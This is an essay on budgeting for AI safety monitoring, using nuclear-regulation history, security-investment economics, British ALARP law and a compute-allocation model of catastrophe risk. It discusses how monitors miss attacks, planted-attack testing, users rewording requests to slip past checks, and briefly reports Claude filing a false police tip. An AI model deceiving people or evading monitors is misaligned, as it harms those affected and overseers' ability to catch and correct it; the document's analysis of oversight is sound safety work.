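Other instruments could have shown the operators their mistake. A thermometer on the pipe beyond the valve gave high readings, but the operators were used to those because the valve had been leaking before the accident. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main controls. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank. When the pressuriser level rose because steam was forming elsewhere in the system, they thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

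More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the important ones looked much like the rest. An operator who needed 20 seconds to read and assess each alarm would have taken 33 minutes to get through 100. The printer that recorded alarms fell so far behind that it was little use for working out what was happening.

The industry had also had a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the fuel survived. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

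An AI developer can repeat the mistake with the light by monitoring what an agent tries to do without checking what happened. One of Anthropic's internal monitors reads only the agents' output. When an agent tries to delete a file, that output includes the command and the agent's later statement that it deleted the right file, but not the computer's reply. Reading the replies too takes more compute, because they can be much longer than the commands, but it is probably worth paying for when the actions matter.

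### What the regulator required, and the cost

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered many changes. Plants had to fit relief valves with indicators of their actual position. Pressurised water reactors needed instruments that showed whether the core had enough cooling, including how close the water was to boiling and how much of it was in the vessel. The NRC also required monitors that would still work in the extreme conditions of an accident, a single display of the most important safety readings, and a technical support centre where engineers could follow an emergency without crowding the control room.

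The valve indicator was almost certainly worth its cost. If it cost $100,000 per reactor (an assumed price), equipping the about 70 U.S. reactors then in operation would have cost $7 million. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Counting only the cleanup, the indicators would have paid for themselves if they lowered the chance of one such accident by 0.7 percentage points.

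ACCERT's accounts indicate roughly how much the whole package adds to the cost of a new station. They include $2.2 million for a technical support centre, so the design evidently reflects the rules that followed the accident. The $81 million should therefore include the new instruments, unless some belong on the supplier's line that ACCERT leaves at zero. If so, they account for at most 3 percent of direct cost, and probably much less, since most of the $81 million would have been necessary anyway.

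The same equipment cost more at existing stations, because owners had to fit it into finished buildings and sometimes shut down the reactor to do so. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour loses about $720,000 in sales each day it is shut down. If installing $5 million of instruments kept it shut down for an extra week, the lost sales would double the cost.

### Gauges for spent fuel after Fukushima

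The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan. The station kept used fuel in deep pools of water, which cooled the fuel and blocked its radiation. Without power, the staff couldn't tell how much water the pools still held. An explosion then wrecked the building around the pool at unit 4, which contained an unusually large amount of hot fuel. The fuel stayed covered, but the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the pool had no water left. The fear that the fuel was exposed distracted people who were also dealing with three melting reactors.

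In March 2012, the NRC ordered American stations to fit each spent fuel pool with a main and a backup level gauge that could run without the station's normal power supply. The gauges had to distinguish three water levels. The highest is enough for the normal cooling system to work, the middle is enough to shield a person standing beside the pool, and the lowest is just above the fuel, where staff must add water without further delay. The NRC specified what staff needed to know to make three decisions, and let the stations choose the technology and the budget.

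If installing a pair of gauges cost $2 million (again an assumption), that would be less than 0.1 percent of the direct cost of a reactor like the one in ACCERT's accounts.

The NRC normally has to show that a new requirement for existing reactors would make them substantially safer and that the improvement justifies the cost. It exempted the pool gauges from that test. Like a cockpit recorder, a gauge helps only if someone acts on its readings, and nobody could convincingly estimate how much that would improve safety. At Fukushima, emergency managers with a working gauge would have seen that they could leave unit 4's pool until later. A regulator could reasonably require gauges costing a couple of million dollars per pool without a full calculation, but the same reasoning would be much harder to accept for a requirement that cost $200 million.

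### Does safety take 20 to 30 percent of the capital?

According to *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), nuclear plants often spend at least 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on "safety protocols and procedures". The post uses the midpoint, 25 percent, as its proposed share of compute for AI safety.

ptd links to two documents but quotes neither. One is record 4833760 in the US Department of Energy's archive of technical reports, with no indication of which passage contains the figure. The other is an appendix that summarises a survey of companies designing small reactors for Europe, where ptd points to an answer from Hitachi. SNETP, a European association for nuclear research, lists that appendix with a report on adapting the supply chain. An answer in such a survey could show what one supplier expected to spend on a planned small reactor.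 It would be poor evidence of what existing nuclear plants "often" spent. The 20 to 30 percent is therefore unconfirmed, and ptd doesn't define which costs it covers.

As a rough check, the next table adds up the items in ACCERT's accounts that exist mainly to prevent or contain accidents, along with some debatable ones.

| Item | Cost | Share of direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Containment building | $182.7m | 7.1% |
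| Emergency cooling and other safeguards | $61.6m | 2.4% |
| Control rods and their drives | $39.5m | 1.5% |
| Building for the control room and diesel generators | $51.6m | 2.0% |
| Emergency feed pump building and backup heat sink structures | $20.2m | 0.8% |
| Radioactive waste treatment and its building | $100.6m | 3.9% |
| Instruments and controls | $81.0m | 3.1% |
| Total | $537.2m | 20.8% |

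Waste treatment is part of ordinary operation, and most of the instruments help to run the plant. Without those two rows, the total falls to 13.8 percent. Control rods are also debatable, since operators need them for every startup and shutdown.

Any such count leaves out the cost of quality requirements. A pump for a nuclear safety system may need extra testing, traceable materials and extensive documentation, which raise its price but aren't listed separately. If such requirements added 10 percent to the price of everything outside the table, they would account for another $186 million and bring the total to 28 percent. A share of 20 to 30 percent is therefore plausible under a broad definition, but it depends on the 10 percent, which is an invented figure.

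Even under the broad definition, instruments and controls, the part that corresponds to monitoring, account for only 3 of the 28 percentage points. Applying the 20 to 30 percent to an AI developer's monitoring budget would mostly compare monitoring with steel, concrete and inspections, which are closer to secure computing systems, restricted permissions and testing before release.

### How costs rose, and how much safety rules had to do with it

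Reactors were becoming much more expensive before Three Mile Island. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, found that the reported cost of new American reactors rose from around $150 per kilowatt of capacity in the late 1960s and early 1970s to $560 in 1976. General prices rose 67 percent between 1968 and 1976. The early figures are unreliable because suppliers such as General Electric had sold complete stations at fixed prices and covered the overruns themselves. But one of the two official series shows an increase from $217 to $560 between 1972 and 1976, after most of those contracts had been completed.

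Montgomery and Quirk blamed most of the cost increases before 1970 on bottlenecks, since utilities had ordered more reactors than suppliers, builders and licensing staff could handle. For the increases after 1970, they gave more weight to the environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards that outside groups had won in the licensing process. They thought the data were too poor for a statistical test, so their study can't show how much of the increase came from safety standards alone.

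The increases continued after the accident. *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), a blog post, compares three stations built by Duke Power. The Oconee reactors, finished in 1973 and 1974, cost $181 per kilowatt. The McGuire reactors, finished in the early 1980s, cost $848, and the Catawba reactors, finished in 1985 to 1987, cost $1,703. Consumer prices rose by a factor of about 2.5 over the period, so the real cost per kilowatt nearly quadrupled. The post argues that incompetence can't explain the increases, because Duke Power had a reputation for efficiency. That is a fair point, but the company also faced high interest rates and an industry-wide shortage of experienced builders.

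A modest rule can become very expensive if it delays construction. Suppose a company spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 10 percent interest. By the time it opens, the station costs $1.28 billion if construction takes five years and $1.67 billion if it takes ten. A $5 million instrument that delayed the opening of the five-year project by a month would add about $11 million in interest. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* mentions design changes that the NRC ordered in the 1970s and 1980s when stations were half built. Companies could have met the same requirements for much less if they had known about them at the design stage.

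People who defend the higher costs as necessary for safety can point to the accidents that led to the rules. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including some for emergency cooling. Cables for systems meant to back each other up ran through the same place, so one fire could disable several systems. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* cites this fire as experience that at least partly justified new standards. The institute generally opposes regulation, which makes the concession more persuasive. According to the paper, though, nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were cost-effective.

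Many rules may instead have added cost but little safety. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017), from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, calls nuclear power one of the safest forms of energy and also the most regulated. This doesn't show that the rules are excessive, because they may be why nuclear power is safe. A better argument is that some rules don't define when a station has done enough. The NRC requires stations to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", so a station that already meets the numerical limits may still have to spend more. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) criticises this standard but suggests that local obstruction may have done more damage. On Long Island, for example, opponents stopped a finished station from opening.

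The same post gives a reason to doubt that regulation was the main obstacle. From the 2000s on, the NRC licensed fourteen new reactors, but companies built only two. The companies planning the other twelve faced cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity. Regulation could still have mattered by making even licensed reactors expensive to build.

The most detailed cost data support a middle position. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Later stations also cost more than the first ones built to the same design, although practice should have made them cheaper. MIT's news article about this research, *Study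 identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, also attributes some of the excess cost to changes in safety rules. The two readings are hard to separate even with these data, because a new rule can raise the cost of supervision as well as concrete.

### What operating stations pay each year

American Action Forum estimated that each American nuclear plant spent $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year on continuing regulatory costs, mostly paperwork. Capital projects to satisfy regulators cost more. Using industry surveys, it reported that spending on these projects rose from $629 million in 2006 to $2 billion in 2015, or from $9.6 million to $32.7 million per plant. The report calls this an increase of more than 340 percent, but the per-plant figure rose by about 240 percent. The later years include work that the NRC ordered after Fukushima, so 2015 may have been unusually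 expensive. At the assumed $2 million, a pair of pool gauges would have been 6 percent of a plant's regulatory capital spending in 2015.

Regulatory capital spending and paperwork together, at $40 million to $48 million, would be 6 to 12 percent of a typical plant's annual costs. *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, puts the average cost of generating nuclear power at $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023, nearly 40 percent less than in 2012 after inflation. A typical plant, often with two reactors, produced about 13 million megawatt-hours in 2015, which would cost $413 million at the 2023 rate and up to about $690 million at the 2012 rate. The 6 to 12 percent excludes the NRC's own fees, roughly $5 million per reactor in recent years.

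The American Action Forum's largest figure is $15.7 billion in regulatory liabilities, or $219 million per plant. Most of that is for disposing of waste in the distant future, so it doesn't indicate yearly spending.

The people who watch the instruments can cost more than the instruments. The NRC requires at least four licensed operators on every shift at a station with one running reactor. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for some leave and training, so four posts take 20. At an assumed $250,000 a year each in pay and overheads, they cost $5 million a year, or $200 million over 40 years, compared with $81 million for the instruments and controls in ACCERT's accounts. Not all of the operators' cost is for monitoring, because they also run the reactor, but the comparison leaves out the technicians who test and repair the instruments.

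Whether the regulatory projects are worth $2 billion a year depends on how much risk they remove. According to ptd's post, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 caused $700 billion in damage. Suppose one year's $2 billion buys improvements that last 20 years and prevent only accidents of that size. To break even, the improvements would have to lower the chance of such an accident in the United States by 1 in 350 over the 20 years. With about 100 reactors, that is 1 in 700,000 per reactor per year.

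The NRC's benchmark for a large, early release of radioactive material is a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor per year. For reactors at that benchmark, one year's projects would have to remove a seventh of the risk to pay for themselves. That is conceivable when the projects fix obvious weaknesses, as the valve indicators did. But if the industry spent $2 billion every year and each year's projects had to pay for themselves, the first seven years would have to remove all of the risk, and the eighth year's projects could not recover their cost.

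The calculation is crude. American reactors have containment buildings and Chernobyl's had nothing comparable, so $700 billion may be far too high for most American accidents. But the projects may also prevent smaller and more frequent accidents. Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months.

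## How to calculate an amount

The FAA judged longer cockpit recordings by how many deaths they would have to prevent to justify their cost. An AI developer can use similar reasoning to set a monitoring budget. It should increase spending on monitoring until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss, which economists call a marginal rule. The developer can work out monitoring's share of the total budget only after finding this amount.

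### Expected loss

Expected loss is the chance of a harmful event multiplied by its cost. A 2 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss gives an expected loss of $200 million a year. If monitoring halves the expected loss, it is worth at most $100 million a year. The table compares amounts like this with a compute bill of $40 billion, close to Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026.

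| Possible loss | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year | Value of halving it | Share of compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | $100 million | 0.25% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | 12.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | $50 million | 0.125% |

The compute bill and the quality of the monitoring are the same in every row, yet the largest answer is 100 times the smallest. A developer knows its compute bill precisely, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar AI accident, because none has happened. The calculation can still help identify what people disagree about. If one manager wants to spend 0.25 percent and another 12.5 percent, they may agree about how well the monitors work and disagree only about how likely a catastrophe is.

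### Counting only harm that someone stops

A monitor prevents a loss only if it detects the problem and someone acts before the damage is done. So

loss prevented = expected loss × share detected × share of the damage that the response avoids

If a developer expects to lose $200 million a year to incidents, its monitor detects 80 percent of them, and its response avoids half of the damage in each one detected, it prevents $80 million in losses a year. Perfect detection would prevent another $20 million. A faster response that avoided three quarters of the damage would instead prevent another $40 million. In this example, the developer should hire people to answer alerts at night before it buys a better classifier.

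Detecting an incident after it happens can still be useful. Anthropic found Claude's false police tip too late to stop it, but could still prevent similar ones. A developer estimating the value of its log reviews should therefore count the repeat incidents they prevent, but not the first incident.

The cost of monitoring should include reviewers, false alarms and delays as well as chips, plus lost sales when chips are scarce. With lost sales included, a monitor that used $100 million of Anthropic's serving capacity would have to prevent more than $172 million of losses to be worth running.

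### The last dollar and the second monitor

The $100 million in the first example is the most the developer should pay for a monitor that halves the loss. If the developer can buy monitoring in smaller pieces, it should usually spend less. Suppose each monitor costs $20 million a year and halves the expected loss that remains after the others.

| Monitors | Total cost | Expected loss left | Loss prevented by the last monitor |
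|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $200m | |
| 1 | $20m | $100m | $100m |
| 2 | $40m | $50m | $50m |
| 3 | $60m | $25m | $25m |
| 4 | $80m | $12.5m | $12.5m |

The developer should buy three monitors, which would cost 0.15 percent of its compute bill. A fourth would cost $20 million and prevent only $12.5 million of losses, so it isn't worth buying, even though all four together would prevent $187.5 million of losses for $80 million.

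If each monitor halves the remaining loss, the second is worth half as much as the first. In the trillion-dollar example, the first would save $5 billion a year and the second another $2.5 billion.

Even this assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. Suppose a developer plants 100 attacks, and each monitor catches 50. If their mistakes are independent, they should catch about 75 between them. But if the first monitor also catches 40 of the second's 50, they catch only 60 between them. The second monitor then catches a fifth of the attacks the first missed, which is worth $20 million in the example, just enough to cover its cost. If both monitors miss the same attacks, the second is worth nothing.

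Two classifiers trained on the same examples could easily miss the same cases. Before buying a second monitor, a developer should therefore test it on the cases the first one misses, because its overall catch rate is a poor guide to how much it would add.

### The 37 percent ceiling from security economics

Economists have worked through the same problem for computer security. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out what *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) calls perhaps the field's most influential model. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if a company spends nothing more on security. Let *L* be the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, so that the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and

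net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The net benefit is highest when one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is the marginal rule. Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of the function *S*, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

A simpler family with the same ceiling shows where the number comes from. Let *E* be the expected loss without monitoring, and suppose that spending *z* lowers it to *E* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then

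*z* / *E* = ln(*kE*) / (*kE*)

*kE* is the loss that the first dollar prevents. If that dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the developer should spend nothing. If it prevents $2.72, the developer should spend 37 percent of its expected loss, the highest share possible. If it prevents $100, the best share is only 4.6 percent, because the developer gets nearly all the protection it needs for very little money. A developer should therefore spend the largest share when its monitors are mediocre, and may be right to spend less as they improve.

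In the example with $20 million monitors, if the developer could buy fractions of a monitor, the first dollar spent would prevent $6.93 of expected loss. The best amount to spend would then be 28 percent of the expected loss, or $56 million, which is close to the cost of three monitors. The 37 percent ceiling is $74 million (0.18 percent of the compute bill) when the expected loss is $200 million, and $3.7 billion (9.2 percent of the bill) when it is $10 billion.

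Gordon and Loeb derived 37 percent of the expected loss as the maximum to spend, but people can easily mistake it for a target. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), for example, describes it as the optimal level of spending. The 37 percent is a share of the expected loss, not of a security budget or a compute bill.

Under the model, the weakest systems don't automatically deserve the most spending. In one of the model's two families, spending achieves nothing if an attack is certain to succeed, so the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) explains that information that is already secure may also gain too little from further spending. Similarly, an AI developer may get more from monitoring an agent with moderate permissions than one that can do irreversible damage in a second.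 It would do better to take away the more dangerous agent's permissions.

### When the ceiling fails

The ceiling depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending always helps, that each dollar helps less than the one before, that the decline is smooth, and that enough money can make the chance of a successful attack as small as the company likes. They did not settle whether 37 percent was the ceiling for every function that meets these conditions.

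It isn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, tried functions in which a company can buy complete protection for a fixed sum *b*:

*S* = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* until spending reaches *b*, and zero after that

Here *k* sets how fast the returns fall. With *k* just above 2, the best amount can come close to half of the expected loss. For example, if complete protection costs $200 million and the expected loss is also $200 million, the company should spend about $100 million, which removes three quarters of the loss. Willemson showed how to adapt the function to satisfy all the original conditions. He then relaxed one smoothness condition and got examples in which the best amount is almost the whole expected loss.

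The extreme case can arise when a monitor reads agents' transcripts. If each attack appears in a single transcript and the monitor reads a random sample, reading twice as many transcripts catches twice as many attacks on average, so the last transcript is worth as much as the first. If reading every transcript costs $190 million and would prevent the entire expected loss of $200 million, the developer should read them all, spending 95 percent of that loss. It could spend less if it could tell which transcripts were riskier and read those first.

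Returns can also rise before they fall. Willemson credits Hausken with earlier counterexamples that didn't assume falling returns. A monitor that flags attacks does little good until a developer also hires people to read the alerts, so the first few million dollars might achieve almost nothing and the next few million a great deal. A developer that tested only a small purchase would wrongly conclude that monitoring isn't worth the money.

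Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest in breaking in. The defender may then be right to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the amount calculated with the original model is generally too low. This matters for AI developers because people who want help with a cyberattack can keep rewording a request until it passes the checks. The original model is also static, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts.

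The biggest weakness is a lack of data. Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume that any of these functions describes a real system. An AI developer would learn more from tests with planted attacks than from using the 37 percent figure, which comes from a model of something else.

### Losses that fall on other people

A company that follows the marginal rule for its own benefit will count only the losses it expects to pay for. Suppose the trillion-dollar accident would bankrupt the developer, costing it and its shareholders $200 billion and everyone else $800 billion. If the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, halving that chance is worth $1 billion a year to the company and $5 billion to society as a whole. The company would limit its monitoring budget to 2.5 percent of its compute bill, although the full loss could justify up to 12.5 percent.

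Gordon and co-authors later added losses to outsiders to the security model. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, they found that counting these losses raises the best spending level by at most 37 percent of outsiders' expected loss. In the example, outsiders' expected loss is $8 billion a year, so spending would rise by at most $2.9 billion. The company's own expected loss of $2 billion would justify at most about $740 million.

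The share of society's losses that a company bears depends on who can make it pay. The 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing about five times the value that American regulators would have put on the lives lost. Airlines had contracts with Boeing and could demand compensation. If an AI agent attacks someone's website, the owner may have no contract with the agent's developer and may never find out who the developer is.

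The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, almost reverses the company's way of counting. HSE expects companies to count deaths, injuries and illness among workers and the public, along with environmental damage where relevant. It doesn't require them to consider their reputation, share price or market share, although it acknowledges that these often affect decisions. A developer deciding for society as a whole would count both lists, without counting the same loss twice. If customers leave for a competitor, though, the developer loses sales but society may lose very little.

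### Britain's gross disproportion test

British law goes further than the marginal rule. Employers must reduce risks to their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal considered this standard in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to HSE, the courts let a company reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost in money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

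In a calculation, this becomes a disproportion factor. A company may reject a measure if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

Under the marginal rule the factor would be 1. No court has set the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's rules of thumb come from evidence given to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station. They suggest a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they suggest 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

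HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25 years, the expected deaths and injuries are worth £9,283, using 2003 values of about £1.3 million per death. If that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

In the $10 billion example, a factor of 2 would raise the ceiling on monitoring from $100 million to $200 million, or 0.5 percent of the compute bill. A factor of 10 would raise it to $1 billion, or 2.5 percent. In the trillion-dollar example, a factor of 10 would raise the ceiling to $50 billion, more than the whole compute bill. Applying these factors to monitoring is only an analogy, because the legal duty covers people's health and safety, and most of an AI developer's losses might be financial.

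*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells inspectors to ignore whether a company can afford a measure, so a British nuclear regulator would not lower the factor because of that last result. If a risk is intolerable, ONR expects the company to stop operating the facility unless there is no safer alternative. A 1 percent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would be 1,000 times the NRC's benchmark for a large release from an American reactor. By that standard, the developer should change or stop what it is doing, and the size of its monitoring budget is secondary.

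ONR usually wants companies to explain in words what more they could do to reduce the risk, and why they shouldn't do it. A calculation can support that argument but not replace it, and companies can't normally use one to avoid established good practice. The method starts from the danger and arrives at a cost, like the safety integrity levels that process plants use. It is harder to apply to AI monitoring, where little practice is established yet. For new kinds of risk, ONR treats good practice as only the start of a more detailed case.

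HSE's rules on costs are easier to apply to AI developers. Companies can count installation, operation, training and lost production, but they must subtract any savings and leave out unnecessary extras. They cannot count postponed production as lost. An AI developer that paused a training run for three days to check an alert should therefore count the cost of the delay, but not the value of the model, which it still expects to finish.

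### Is the extra margin justified?

The best reason for a factor above 1 is uncertainty. HSE notes that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a measure that narrowly fails the test might be worthwhile. But a developer can also allow for uncertainty by using a pessimistic estimate of the risk. If it triples the estimated risk and then applies a factor of 10, it will spend up to 30 times its original estimate of the benefit, perhaps without meaning to.

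A high factor can also divert money from better uses. If a company spends £93,000 to prevent £9,283 of expected harm, it can't spend that money on another measure that might prevent ten times as much harm. This especially matters for a developer with limited chips, since an excessive check on one product may leave another unmonitored.

Britain is reconsidering the gross disproportion test for its nuclear industry. A government taskforce recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Burges Salmon, a law firm, links this to a court's criticism of gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) blames excessive caution for costly upgrades that bring no health benefit. It gives the example of a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average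 person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources.

In March 2026, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. A think tank judged that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by late September (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some key clarifications, including how to define risk, were more than 90 days late.

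### Gan's model of a developer's compute

The methods so far put a price on harm. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead asks how much a developer can reduce the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, for a given sacrifice by its customers. Gan models a developer that starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

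The model covers 18 months, during which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Two kinds of danger build up along the way. One grows with the time the developer spends using a model of a given capability, and the other with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

monthly risk = (risk from time + risk from capability gains) × e^(−*S*)

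Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves all later risk. Half of the original learning continues without any dedicated compute, because the developer learns from watching its models in use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, *s*:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Gan lets a regulator take away 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the regulator moves compute from customers to safety at a constant rate, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and customers' share falls to 35.2 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because Gan assumes the last units of compute are worth less to them. Safety research gets almost three times as much compute and progresses 36 percent faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75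 to 58 percent.

With better timing, the same sacrifice lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. Safety research starts with more than a third of the compute and drops back to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. What the developer learns early protects it for longer, and early compute is worth less to customers because there is less of it and the models are weaker. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

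### Who should give up the compute

The regulator could also take compute from capability research. Each percentage point moved from research to safety reduces the risk 25 percent more than a point taken from customers does, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But the move also delays the finished system and its benefits to customers.

The better source of compute for extra safety research depends on how much customers can use once capability research ends. If they can immediately use all the compute it frees, raising their share from 45 to 95 percent of the total, delay hurts them a lot and the extra compute should come from their share. If they can use no more than their original 45 percent, delay hurts them little and some of the compute should also come from capability research. The answer changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of the total.

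The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that monitoring should be funded from capability research. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the 73 percent includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models.

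Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further, but by less with each step. These results are for a case where customers can use all the freed compute and the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent.

| Value customers give up | Chance of catastrophe if customers provide all the compute | If capability research may also provide some |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
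| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

In the last column, the first 11.5 percent that customers give up lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points per percent. The next 23 percent lowers it by 0.7 points per percent, and the final step by 0.4.

The model doesn't determine where to stop, because Gan chose the 11.5 percent as a policy setting. Applying the marginal rule would require putting a dollar value on the catastrophe. At $1 trillion, which is surely too low for losing control of AI, cutting the chance from 25 to 14 percent would be worth about $110 billion. Society should give up two months of AI services if they are worth less than that. It would have to repeat the comparison for each additional step.

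### What the results depend on

The starting risks are assumptions. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The assumed effectiveness of safety research comes from the same example, in which more careful development lowers the risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. If the pause only lowered the risk to 50 percent, the best result with customers paying would be 58 percent instead of 51. If it lowered the risk to 30 percent, the best result would be 43 percent.

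The assumption that danger ends when AI surpasses top experts matters even more. When Gan tested a simple rule with fixed shares of compute in a version of the model where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe was 99 percent, despite the extra safety research. The advice about who should pay hardly changed, so it is more robust than the model's forecasts of risk.

The model covers all safety research and does not treat monitoring separately. A share of 14.8 percent would be $5.9 billion of a $40 billion compute bill, but that money would also pay for work on training safer models and understanding how models behave. The advice to spend early also does not apply to running monitors, because a check on an agent protects only against what that agent is doing at the time, while safety knowledge from the first month still helps in the eighteenth. Three quarters of the original risk falls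 in the second half of the growth in capability, so a developer would want to develop its monitors early and do most of its checking late.

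## Proposals for a fixed share

A developer that sets its monitoring budget by expected loss has to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened. With a fixed share, the developer or a regulator picks a percentage and skips the estimate. The main proposals range from 5 percent to a third. The percentages apply to different totals, and none is for monitoring alone.

### A third of research budgets

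In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They loosely described this amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", though capabilities could still get twice as much.

They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. They argued that being unprepared for powerful AI would be far worse than preparing too early, and that bigger models and more compute would not be enough to solve the main safety problems. These are good reasons to spend much more than 3 percent, but they don't show that the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

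The money would cover nine areas of research. Oversight and interpretability are the closest to monitoring, and work on resilience would include tools to detect attacks that use AI. Other areas include reducing bias and testing models for dangerous abilities. If a developer divided the money equally among the nine areas, oversight and interpretability would together get about 7 percent of its R&D budget. Running classifiers on customer traffic probably wouldn't count, because it isn't research.

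### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's compute grew. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20 percent of what it had in 2023 is about 0.7 percent of what it has in 2026. It was also unclear from the wording whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year.

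In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the 20 percent. OpenAI had not published its total compute or how much of it the team used, so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the pledge.

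### 25 percent at a set level of capability

In a November 2026 forum post, ptd proposes that developers commit to devoting 25 percent of compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210.

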